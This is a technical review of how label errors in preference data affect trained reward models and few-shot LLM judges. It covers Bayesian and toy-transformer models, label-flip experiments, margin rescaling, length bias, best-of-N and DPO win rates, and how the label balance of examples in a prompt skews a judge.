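How much a wrong example matters depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts follow its examples. A simple way to reason about this is to treat in-context learning as Bayesian updating. Let there be two possible standards: the usual one from the judge's earlier training, and a rival that reverses the verdicts on pairs like those in the prompt. Then

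odds of usual to rival = prior odds × L^(right − wrong), where L = (1 − a)/a

"Right" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and incorrect examples, and a is the error rate that the judge in effect assumes its examples have.

If the prior odds are 20 to 1 and a is 25%, then L = 3, and six right examples and two wrong ones raise the odds to 1,620 to 1. The rival wins only if at least six of the eight examples are wrong, which happens in 0.4% of prompts at e = 25% and in about 3% at e = 37%. If the standard is new to the judge and the prior odds are even, the rival wins in 7% of prompts at e = 25% and 23% at e = 37%, with ties split equally. Wrong examples more easily mislead a judge that treats examples as nearly always correct. If a = 1%, then L = 99, and one wrong example on its own overturns the 20-to-1 prior.

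The count of right and wrong labels can be misleading because some examples don't help distinguish the two standards. When its label is reversed, the morning-star pair from HH-RLHF fits the rule "prefer the shorter answer". If the two responses in each of the other examples are about equally long, those examples provide no evidence against that rule, and the single error could have a large effect on judgments of pairs that differ in length.

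The Bayesian model describes a judge's behaviour and is not an established mechanism. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly frames in-context learning as a choice between a zero-shot prior and a classifier induced by the examples, but this framing organises measurements and doesn't show that language models compute Bayesian odds. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites a rival line of work in which the language model imitates gradient descent on its examples as it reads them. The Bayesian model implies that the order and label balance of the examples shouldn't matter once the number of errors is fixed. If either does matter, the Bayesian model is at best incomplete.

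### What toy transformers add

Researchers have worked out the effect of noisy examples more exactly in small artificial systems. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) studies a very simple in-context classifier. It multiplies each example by its label, +1 or −1, averages the results, and compares the new case with that average. Random label flips at rate e multiply the useful part of the average by (1 − 2e), the same factor as in training, and do not change its direction. With only 20 examples, however, the random part of the average remains large.

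When up to 40% of the labels in the prompt were flipped, the classifier often reproduced the wrong labels on the prompt's examples but still classified new cases correctly, which researchers call benign overfitting. This probably happens because, in hundreds of dimensions, an example overlaps strongly with itself and hardly at all with a new case. Nobody knows whether a judge's internal representations of pairs of chatbot answers are spread out in this way.

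In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026), a small transformer learned essentially the same classification algorithm when 30% of the labels were wrong as when none were.

Shi and colleagues derive that, for a one-layer transformer that predicts numbers, label noise adds an error of about rσ²/M, where r is a measure of model size, σ² is the variance of the noise and M is the number of examples. Doubling the number of examples therefore halves the added error. A larger model has a larger added error because it also picks up minor features of the examples, and the noise in them.

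In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a similar task and estimated how much of each of six kinds of noise they tolerated. The limits were lowest for occasional errors of a fixed size (0.22) and noise that multiplies the label (0.23), and were at least 0.39 for the other four. Those two kinds are the most similar to flipped labels, so the generally reassuring results for smooth noise may not apply to preference data. Transformers trained with noisy labels were more robust to heavy noise in the prompt, which in Bayesian terms would correspond to a larger *a*.

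None of these toy systems has prior knowledge of which answers are good. They can help explain how examples combine, but not the zero-shot skill that a real judge can fall back on.

### Predictions for the two architectures

| | Reward model | Few-shot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Nearly flat at low e if data are plentiful, then steep towards 50%. Steeper from the start with little data, memorised labels or errors on close pairs. | Nearly flat at low e if the judge already knows the standard. Steeper if the standard is unfamiliar or the judge follows its examples closely. |
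| Accuracy at e = 50% | 50%, which is chance. | On average somewhat below the judge's own zero-shot accuracy. |
| Spread between runs | Small, and growing as e nears 50%. | Large at ordinary error rates if the judge follows its examples, and smaller with more examples. |

The predictions in the reward model's column assume that labels are flipped at random. The model's margins should start to shrink with the first few wrong labels, well before its accuracy changes. If more than half the labels are wrong for some kinds of pair, accuracy should level off below what clean labels would give, however large the dataset.

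The predictions in the judge's column are less certain because they depend on a prior and a value of a that nobody has measured. With prior odds of 20 to 1 and L = 3, about 14% of eight-example prompts would make the judge favour the rival standard at e = 50%, which is why the table puts average accuracy below the zero-shot level. L also determines how much the judge gains from correct examples, so a judge that barely reacts to wrong labels should gain little from right ones, unless it can recognise the errors from what it already knows.

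## What do wrong labels do to a trained reward model?

In most experiments on this question, researchers flip a share of the training labels and measure a reward model's accuracy on test pairs whose labels they left unchanged. As predicted, accuracy barely falls at first and drops steeply as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, but the small early drop understates the damage to the model.

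### Is a reward model "noise invariant"?

In an early version of the experiment in 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and SafeRLHF) and trained reward models on each dataset from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 kept more than 90%. They called all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

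A percentage of peak accuracy makes the loss look small, because a coin toss already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, it keeps 90% of its accuracy. But its lift, meaning its lead over a coin toss, shrinks from 20 points to 13, so it keeps only 65% of its lift. A reward model that starts at 70% and loses all its lift still keeps 71% of its accuracy. The table converts the results of Shen and colleagues for three possible starting accuracies.

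| Share of accuracy kept | Lift kept, starting from 65% | Starting from 70% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.9% (their lowest) | 9% | 26% | 44% |
| 90% | 57% | 65% | 73% |
| 95.4% (their highest) | 80% | 84% | 88% |

The best results still look robust after this conversion, but the Llama2-7B reward model on HH-RLHF, which had the worst result, lost more than half its lift at any of these starting accuracies.

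For three of the four base models, HH-RLHF was the dataset with the largest loss. One likely reason is that it already contained many errors. If a share e₀ of the labels is wrong and the experimenter flips a random share f, the total error rate is

e = e₀ + f(1 − 2e₀)

If researchers and crowdworkers err equally, an estimated 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong (e₀ = 25%), and flipping 30% of the labels brings the total to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that contradict a trained model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 6% in UltraFeedback. The 39% covers 321,600 items, twice the number of training pairs, so the program apparently checked each response separately. A decent response that lost to a better one could therefore look mislabelled,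 and the 39% is not an error rate for pairs. Still, the gap between the two datasets fits the results of Shen and colleagues.

SafeRLHF does not fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of the labels in a version of that dataset, yet Llama2-7B kept just 84.9% of its accuracy on it. The sample-size rule may explain the loss instead. Under that rule, flipping 30% of correct labels should do about as much harm as discarding five pairs in six, or halving the dataset about 2.6 times. Of the four datasets, extra data helped most on SafeRLHF, where each doubling added 2.4% to 4.7% to accuracy. Losing 2.6 doublings should therefore lower accuracy by about 6% to 12%, and the measured losses were 6% to 15%. This rough check supports the idea that random flips do harm mainly by reducing the amount of useful data.

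The reward models' probabilities changed more visibly than their accuracy. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the probabilities moved towards 50%. Flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback reduced calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives and how often it is right, from 0.183 to 0.086. This shows that the reward models trained on the original labels had been overconfident, so some of the loss of confidence was a correction. The lower error doesn't mean the models judged better, because a model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a calibration error of zero but can't tell which response is better.

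### From 0% to 50% flips

Wu measured a fuller curve on HH-RLHF with two reward models, one built on DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion. Each trained for one pass over all 160,800 pairs, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. The table gives the results for DeBERTa. With 50% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell 17.4 points to about chance, so it started at about 67%.

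| Labels flipped (f) | Total error rate if 25% were already wrong | Accuracy points lost | Lift kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.9 | 95% |
| 20% | 35% | 2.5 | 86% |
| 30% | 40% | 4.5 | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 17.4 | about 0% |

Wu estimates that only 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong. If the true figure is closer to 25%, as in the second column, the experiment started with a substantial share of wrong labels. The reward model still kept about three-quarters of its starting lift when the total error rate reached 40%, because random errors cancel out well across this many pairs.

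The test labels contain errors too, which makes every loss look smaller. If a share t of the test labels is wrong at random, then

measured lift = (1 − 2t) × true lift

At t = 25%, the measured 67% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 85%, and the 4.5-point loss at 30% flips would correspond to a true loss of 9 points. The share of lift kept stays the same because the factor cancels out, so it is better than points lost for comparing datasets. The correction only works for random errors. If annotators made the same systematic mistakes in the training and test labels, a reward model that has learned those mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them.

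The drop in accuracy also understates how many individual verdicts change. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but its verdict differed from that of the model trained on unflipped labels for 11.3% of test pairs. By the test labels, about 6.1% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% flipped, 20.4% of verdicts changed. Some of these changes would probably occur without any flips, since training runs with different random seeds rarely agree on every close pair.

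Most of the verdicts that changed were probably weak. The original model gave correct, high-confidence verdicts on 39% of test pairs, but with 50% of the labels flipped, almost no pairs got such verdicts. High-confidence mistakes did not become more common. As in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the reward models became less confident but did not learn a reversed standard.

### How much of the lost margin is only rescaling?

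The reward margin fell much faster than accuracy, which dropped only slightly. Wu fitted a curve to the average margin on the test pairs and found that the margin halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Theory predicts that flipped labels shrink the margin even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly, so Wu's description of this result as the reward signal halving may make the damage sound worse than it is.

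Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, isolated this effect by training a reward model on a single pair with a known correct answer. The model's probability for the better response settled near 80% when they flipped 20% of the pair's labels and near 60% when they flipped 40%, so it ranked the responses correctly both times. They also derived a formula that recovers the original margin from the shrunken one if the error rate is known, so this kind of shrinkage loses no information about the pair.

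By the same theory, rescaling alone should halve the average margin at 25% flips or earlier. When opinion on a pair is almost evenly split, flipping a fraction f of the labels multiplies the ideal margin by 1 − 2f, so the margin halves at 25% flips. Clearer pairs lose margin faster. If 95% of the original labels favour one response, the margin halves at 15% flips.

Rescaling alone could halve DeBERTa's margin at 16.3% flips, but only if about 94% of labels favoured the same response on a typical pair. HH-RLHF's labels probably agree less than that. If a quarter of them are random errors, no more than 75% can favour either response, and rescaling predicts halving at 23% to 25% flips. It would then account for roughly two-thirds of the margin that DeBERTa lost at 16.3%. The other third could be real damage to the ranking, or overconfidence that the flips removed. If the existing errors fall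 mainly on close pairs, the labels on clear pairs agree more often, and rescaling could account for nearly all of the lost margin.

Gemma's result is harder to explain, because an ideal fit keeps less than half its margin once more than 25% of labels are flipped. Something other than the labels must have limited the margins of the Gemma model trained on unflipped data. Training may have ended too early. Common optimisers partly even out the size of training steps, so after a single pass the margins may depend more on the number of steps than on how consistent the labels are. The estimate also comes from only three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

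Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more errors, since Gemma's margin halved later. The results of Shen and colleagues don't show a simple trend. On all four datasets, their 1-billion-parameter model kept slightly more of its accuracy than the 350-million one, but Llama2-7B kept less than the 1-billion model. Earlier training may matter more than size. The chat version of Llama2-7B kept 92.7% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, against 78.9% for the base version. The chat version's developers had already used part of that dataset for RLHF, so it had probably learned much of the standard before it was trained on the flipped labels.

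### More reliance on length

Wu also compared the reward scores with simple features of the text. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with no flipped labels, 0.22 at 10% and 20% flips, and 0.29 at 30%. Length could therefore account for only a small share of the variation in scores, but that share (the squared correlation) grew from under 3% to about 8% as the useful part of the score shrank.

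A reward model's score reflects both what it learned from the labels and tendencies that come from its pretrained network and the training process. Randomly flipping labels weakens only what the model learns from them, so the other tendencies account for more of the score. With 50% of the labels flipped, they carried no information, but the model still tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.39). It also agreed with the original model on 56% of test pairs, while two unrelated models would agree on about 50%. A shared preference for longer answers could explain the extra agreement.

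A reward model can score well on part of a benchmark without learning anything about quality from its labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained one reward model entirely on random labels and tested it on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models. It scored 44% on the difficult chat pairs and 48% on the safety pairs, but 67% on the reasoning pairs. The labels contained no information about quality, so they can't explain the 67%. Either some surface feature separates good from bad answers in that category, or the model had a useful tendency before it saw any labels. A developer who looked only at the reasoning score would think that training had partly worked.

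### When the flips fall on close pairs

The experiments so far spread the flips evenly. In another test, Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, whereas flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa changed its verdict on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin flips and on 23% after the large-margin flips.

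Two other experiments seem to conflict with this result. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found no significant difference in harm at the same error rate. Aouad and colleagues changed 33.6% of labels, also mostly on close pairs, and their reward models still learned.

The results probably differ because Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, so the model consistently learned the wrong ranking from them. In the other two experiments, the simulated annotators were more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, so the error rate stayed at or below 50% even on the closest pairs. Real annotators tend towards guessing when they are unsure, which is much closer to what those two experiments simulated. Wu's test is therefore a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, but it could represent a systematic bias that decides most close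 calls, such as a preference for answers with made-up links.

The mild effect of reversing the clear pairs is more puzzling. A wrong label on a pair that the model ranks confidently produces a large update, and here all the clearest pairs pushed the model in the wrong direction together. One would expect this to do more harm than reversing pairs that the model scored almost equally. Wu doesn't specify how the margins that defined the two groups were computed, so this part of the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

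Xu and colleagues flipped preference labels with a probability that depended on the pair of responses, and found that accuracy fell rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose. They tested chatbots trained with DPO and with SimPO, a related method, and inferred each chatbot's preferences from the probabilities it assigned to the responses. The result confirms that input-dependent errors do harm, but not that they do more harm than the same number of random flips.

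### Random replacement and larger datasets

Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a share of their labels with random ones rather than flipping them. The labels had seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Three of the seven levels favor the wrong response and one is a tie, so replacing half the labels makes about 21% of all labels favor the wrong response and turns another 7% into ties. The error rate in the table excludes ties.

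| Labels replaced at random | Approximate error rate (e) | RewardBench accuracy | Lift kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 100% |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 89% |
| 50% | 23% | 0.757 | 75% |
| 75% | 36% | 0.722 | 65% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 9% |

The error rates assume that the original labels were right. The reward model was built on Llama-3.1-8B and used a loss designed for graded labels instead of the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. It lost more lift at an 11% error rate than Wu's model did with 10% of labels flipped, as expected with fewer than 9,000 training pairs. On RM-Bench, a second benchmark, accuracy hardly changed with a quarter of the labels replaced (0.655 against 0.654) and fell to 0.629 with half replaced.

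Small differences in this table mean little. Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by a single level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. Shifting every label gave 0.846, and shifting three-quarters of them gave 0.808. More noise should not improve the result, so a gap of about four points could come from chance in training. The fall from 0.843 to 0.804 is about the same size. The fall to 0.757 is stronger evidence of a real effect.

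Aouad and colleagues found that extra data kept helping when many labels were wrong. They used scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels wrong. They then trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to select answers. The quality of the selected answers rose with training size at about the slow rate that their theory predicts. The predicted curve explained 95% to 96% of the variation between training sizes, compared with about 99% when the same models were trained on correct labels.

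This is good evidence that a reward model can still learn when a third of its labels are wrong. It is weaker evidence of how much worse the errors make the model, because the fit describes only the shape of the curve. A noisy curve could fit well and still be much lower than the clean one. The team also used the true scores to choose how many candidate answers each reward model should select from, which a developer with only noisy labels could not do.

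### Does the damage reach the chatbot?

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Halving all the scores would not change which answer wins. So if label errors make best-of-N selection worse, they have damaged the ranking of the answers, not just changed the scale of the scores.

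Wu generated 64 candidate answers for each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to select one, and scored the selected answers with the model trained on unflipped labels. With no flipped labels, the selected answers scored 0.335 reward points higher than a random answer. This gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose and was effectively zero at 50%. Every reward model's own score for its selected answer still rose as the number of candidates increased.

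The score is mathematically certain to rise, even if the scores are random. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the scores measure. The result is still a useful warning, because a developer who tracks only the reward model's own score will see steady improvement even when selection has achieved nothing. Wu's test has a weak standard of quality, though, because the model that scored the picks had also learned from HH-RLHF. The experiment therefore measures how far the other models diverged from that model, and it could not detect any faults they share.

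Wang and colleagues ran a more independent test in 2026. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and in a dataset of Reddit summaries, trained reward models on the result, and used them to pick the best of 20 answers from a chatbot. GPT-5 then compared each pick with the chatbot's default answer. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the pick won, so about 50% means the picks were no better than the default answers. The researchers also trained the same chatbots directly on the flipped pairs with DPO.

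| Chatbot and dataset | Best of 20: win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% flips | DPO: win rate at 0%, 20% and 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 63.4, 55.5, 43.9 | 75.4, 68.2, 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3, 76.2, 63.3 | 73.9, 65.4, 54.5 |

In all eight cases, performance fell more when flipped labels rose from 20% to 40% than when they rose from 0% to 20%. The drops at 20% were mostly moderate. For best-of-20 selection, win rate fell by 1.7 to 7.9 points at 20% flips and by another 7.3 to 12.9 points at 40%. Qwen's reward model on HH-RLHF had the lowest starting win rate, 63.4%, and the worst outcome. At 40% flips, its picks lost to the default answer more often than they won.

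Gao and colleagues reported a larger effect in 2024, finding that 10 more points of noise can lower win rate by up to 30 points. They trained chatbots with DPO and used a larger reward model both to supply the correct labels and to judge the results. Before they added noise, their labels therefore had no errors by the standard they tested against, unlike the labels in experiments that add flips to human labels. Ten more points of noise lowered win rate by 20 to 30 points only when the error rate was already above 40%, and by less than 10 points when it was below 30%. Even at 45%, the trained chatbots beat their starting versions more than half the time, but training on completely random labels made them worse.

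The newer results fit this pattern over the range they tested. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the largest loss in win rate worked out to about 6.5 points for every 10 percentage points of labels flipped. They flipped at most 40% of the labels, just short of the range where Gao and colleagues found the steepest losses.

### Why accuracy can look stable while the chatbot gets worse

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing results at different error rates. The claim that reward models are noise invariant rests on tests with 30% of labels flipped, while the 30-point loss in win rate occurred with more than 40% flipped. Pairwise accuracy also falls steeply at these higher rates. DeBERTa lost 12.9 of its 17.4 points of lift as flips rose from 30% to 50%.

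The two measures also have different scales. A simple model shows how they are related. Suppose that the reward model's scores and the true quality of the candidate answers both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then

pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

and the average gain in quality from best-of-N selection is proportional to ρ. When accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, ρ falls from 0.59 to 0.40, so selection keeps about 68% of its gain. That is close to the 65% of the lift that remains and far from the 90% of the accuracy. In this model, nothing unusual happens between the reward model and the chatbot. A developer who looks at raw accuracy simply underestimates the loss from the start.

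Other differences can make the outcome worse than the formula suggests. The test pairs in a preference dataset come from older chatbots, whereas the reward model has to rank answers from the chatbot in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) warns that agreement with labels on a fixed set of pairs doesn't establish that a reward model's preferences will be reliable on answers the chatbot produces later. It also matters which pairs the reward model gets wrong, because some affect training more than others. A reward model that overrates length may make few mistakes on test pairs whose answers are similar in length, but many more once the chatbot starts to write longer answers.

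Even without label flips, the most accurate reward model is not always the most useful one. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on RewardBench, but 70-billion-parameter models did best in best-of-N selection.

Rescaling, which best-of-N selection ignores, can matter in reinforcement learning. Developers usually train the chatbot to maximise

reward score − β × distance from the original chatbot

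where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. If label errors halve all the scores and β stays the same, the effect is the same as doubling β, and the chatbot learns less from a ranking that may be perfectly good. The developer can undo this by lowering β or by standardising the scores, but neither step repairs a ranking that the errors have damaged.

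## What do wrong examples do to a prompted judge?

Most experiments on wrong examples in a prompt involve classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Even for these tasks, researchers disagreed in 2022 about whether the labels matter.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues gave six language models prompts with 16 labelled examples, then replaced every label with a random one, which means e = 50% on a two-way task. Average scores fell by only 2.6 points in classification tasks and 1.7 points in multiple-choice tasks. When all 16 labels were wrong, the models kept over 90% of the benefit of correct examples in three of four tests. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points.

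Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. With standard prompting, using random English words as labels lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to that paper, measured how accuracy changed with the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets. In its own set-up, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.31 points on average. At that slope, an error rate of 16% would lower accuracy by about 5 points, and one of 25% by about 8. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 across datasets. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points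 higher with all labels correct than with all labels wrong.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Min and colleagues reported averages over many datasets, and they note that several of their models did little better than guessing on many of those datasets. If a model is only guessing when the labels are correct, wrong labels can't lower its accuracy much. The same pattern appears in the reply, where the datasets with slopes below 0.1 were ones on which the model struggled anyway.

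Part of the 80-point gap may also come from how often each label appears in the prompt. Suppose 90% of posts are harmless, so most examples in a prompt carry the label "harmless". A model that always repeats the most common label in its prompt scores 90%. With every label reversed, the same model calls every post hateful and scores 10%. To check for this, the reply reports results for prompts with balanced labels, drawn from several unbalanced datasets. The slope was smaller but still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and 0.31 for GPT-J, so label imbalance accounts for only part of the effect.

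A modern judge's instructions already name the possible verdicts and specify the output format, which is much of what Min and colleagues think examples provide. An example then has less to add apart from its label, so wrong labels might matter more for a judge than they did for the models of 2022. But the researchers who replied to Min and colleagues also found that more detailed task descriptions made models less sensitive to wrong labels, and judge prompts tend to be detailed.

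### Larger models follow wrong labels further

In the main experiments on wrongly labelled examples, stronger models followed the wrong labels more closely than weaker models did.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the example labels on six two-way classification tasks, with 16 examples per class. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model had largely adopted the reversed rule. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and again the larger models lost more accuracy.

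The two teams explain this differently. Wei and colleagues attribute it to an ability that models gain with size, which is to learn a rule from the prompt even if it contradicts their earlier training. Shi and colleagues attribute it to distraction, in line with their theory that larger models pick up more of the noise in their examples. To test this, they added an irrelevant sentence to an example and measured how strongly the model's attention linked each sentence to the label. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mostly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both.

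If a large model is good at learning rules, a few wrong examples should matter little. It should learn the rule that most of the examples support and do well at an error rate of 16% or 25%. If it is easily distracted, every wrong example should make its judgments worse. Flipping every label in the prompt can't distinguish these explanations, because the flipped labels form a consistent rule. The fall to 22.5% therefore doesn't show that large models judge poorly at realistic error rates.

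Most judges have also had instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and this may make them less likely to follow wrong examples. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. When all the example labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so tuning had not made it ignore its examples. Tuning seems to have made the model rely more on what words like "positive" already mean. It doesn't protect every model, since text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels even though it belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family.

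*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports results on eight classification tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% with no examples and 79.3% with eight correct ones, but only 52.8% when all eight labels were inverted. The table averages the paper's results for the same model with fewer examples.

| Examples (k) | All labels correct | All labels inverted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
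| 1 | 72.7% | 70.4% | 2 |
| 2 | 74.8% | 65.9% | 9 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 62.1% | 16 |
| 8 | 79.3% | 52.8% | 26 |

A single wrong example did almost no harm, even though it was the only evidence in the prompt. The damage came from several wrong examples that agreed with each other. At a realistic error rate, most of the other examples would contradict a wrong one, so the bottom row is closer to a worst case than to the expected result.

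The base version of the same model, without instruction tuning, averaged 79.7% with eight correct examples and 47.2% with eight inverted ones. Its drop of about 32 points, compared with 26 for the tuned version, fits the comparison between PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Google's Gemma 3 models, all instruction-tuned, give mixed support for the effect of size. The gap at eight examples was 15 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 12 for the 4-billion and 25 for the 12-billion.

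With eight inverted examples, the base Llama model's accuracy was 37% on one sentiment task and 41% on another, so at least this model had partly learned the reversed rule. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot learn inverted labels, because none of their answers was both correct and in line with the inverted labels. But no answer could be both, since an inverted label is wrong by definition.

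### Correct labels in the wrong proportions

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, November 2026) tests an actual judge, though not a pairwise one. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compares a model's answer to a question about a video with a reference answer and outputs yes or no. Its few-shot prompt contains four examples, and the experiment varied how many were labeled yes, without deliberately corrupting any labels.

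The judge assessed 200 answers from NExT-QA and 200 from MSVD-QA, and it assessed the same answers with each of four sets of examples. Two people also assessed every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% of answers in one dataset and 86% in the other, and a language model settled the rest. In the resulting human consensus, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted.

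| Verdicts in the four examples | NExT-QA: judge accepts | NExT-QA: judge agrees with consensus | MSVD-QA: judge accepts | MSVD-QA: judge agrees with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 69.5% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 63.5% | 83.0% | 67.5% |

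With three examples labeled yes, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three labeled no, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7 when given the three yes examples, while the other prompts led to roughly equal numbers of each error.

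The prompt with three yeses didn't make the judge less accurate overall, because the extra wrong acceptances replaced wrong rejections. In the agreement columns, which are calculated from the paper's error counts, the judge's agreement with people under this prompt was between that of the two balanced prompts on both datasets. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the extra wrong acceptances, but anyone who used the judge to report a system's success rate would have inflated that rate by 20 to 30 points.

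Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards yes, so extra yes labels increase the bias while extra no labels only cancel it. They didn't record the probabilities that would confirm this. Their results with balanced prompts offer little support, because the judge then accepted about as many answers as people did.

Each unbalanced proportion also has only one set of examples, and the set with three yeses had a different mix of question types from the others. The team argues that the different mix can't explain the jump because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types. But that figure is for the test questions, and the different mix was in the prompt. Prompts with a single example provide better evidence. Acceptance rates were 5.1 and 7.4 points higher with a yes example than with a no, and one of the yes prompts came from a set with the usual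 question mix. However, the single-example prompts also went to the model that wrote the answers, which complicates the comparison. The direction of the bias is fairly believable, but its size could easily change with another set of examples.

The choice of examples mattered even when the proportions were the same. Agreement differed between the two balanced prompts by 6.5 points on NExT-QA and 7.5 on MSVD-QA. With one example, the acceptance rate on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% over five draws, a spread of 18 points. Some of that spread must come from changes in the answers, because the answering model saw the example too. With four examples, the spread shrank to 4.2 points, excluding the set with three yeses.

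A single draw can therefore be misleading. The first example the team drew raised the NExT-QA score by 16.1 points over the zero-shot prompt, but the average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wrong labels would add to this variation, since some draws contain more of them than others.

### How one wrong label can unbalance a prompt

Suppose a developer picks two good answers and two bad ones as examples and asks an annotator for the verdicts. If the annotator mistakenly accepts a bad answer, the prompt contains three yeses and one no, the same proportions that inflated the judge's acceptance rate. If the annotator mistakenly rejects a good one, the prompt contains one yes and three noes, which did no visible harm. If Ahmad and colleagues' result carries over, the effect of a single error depends heavily on its direction.

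If labels flip at random, a set that should have two yeses and two noes ends up with at least three yeses 16% of the time at e = 10%, 21% at e = 16% and 27% at e = 25%. Nobody has tested such a prompt. It might do more harm than the one in the study, because at least one of its yeses would also be wrong.

Label errors unbalance a prompt only if the developer chose the cases before anyone labelled them. A developer who picks two examples with a recorded yes and two with a recorded no has a balanced prompt, however many of those labels are wrong. Chance may unbalance more prompts than label errors do. If half the recorded labels in a pool are yes, 31% of random four-example draws contain at least three yeses, even when every label is correct.

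In a pairwise judge, flipping one label in a balanced set of four examples leaves three As or three Bs. This probably biases the judge towards the response in the majority position. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this, and their one-sided result may not carry over, because a judge might have a general bias towards answering yes but there is no similar reason to expect one towards A. Unless the judge is already biased towards one position, three As and three Bs should do about equal harm.

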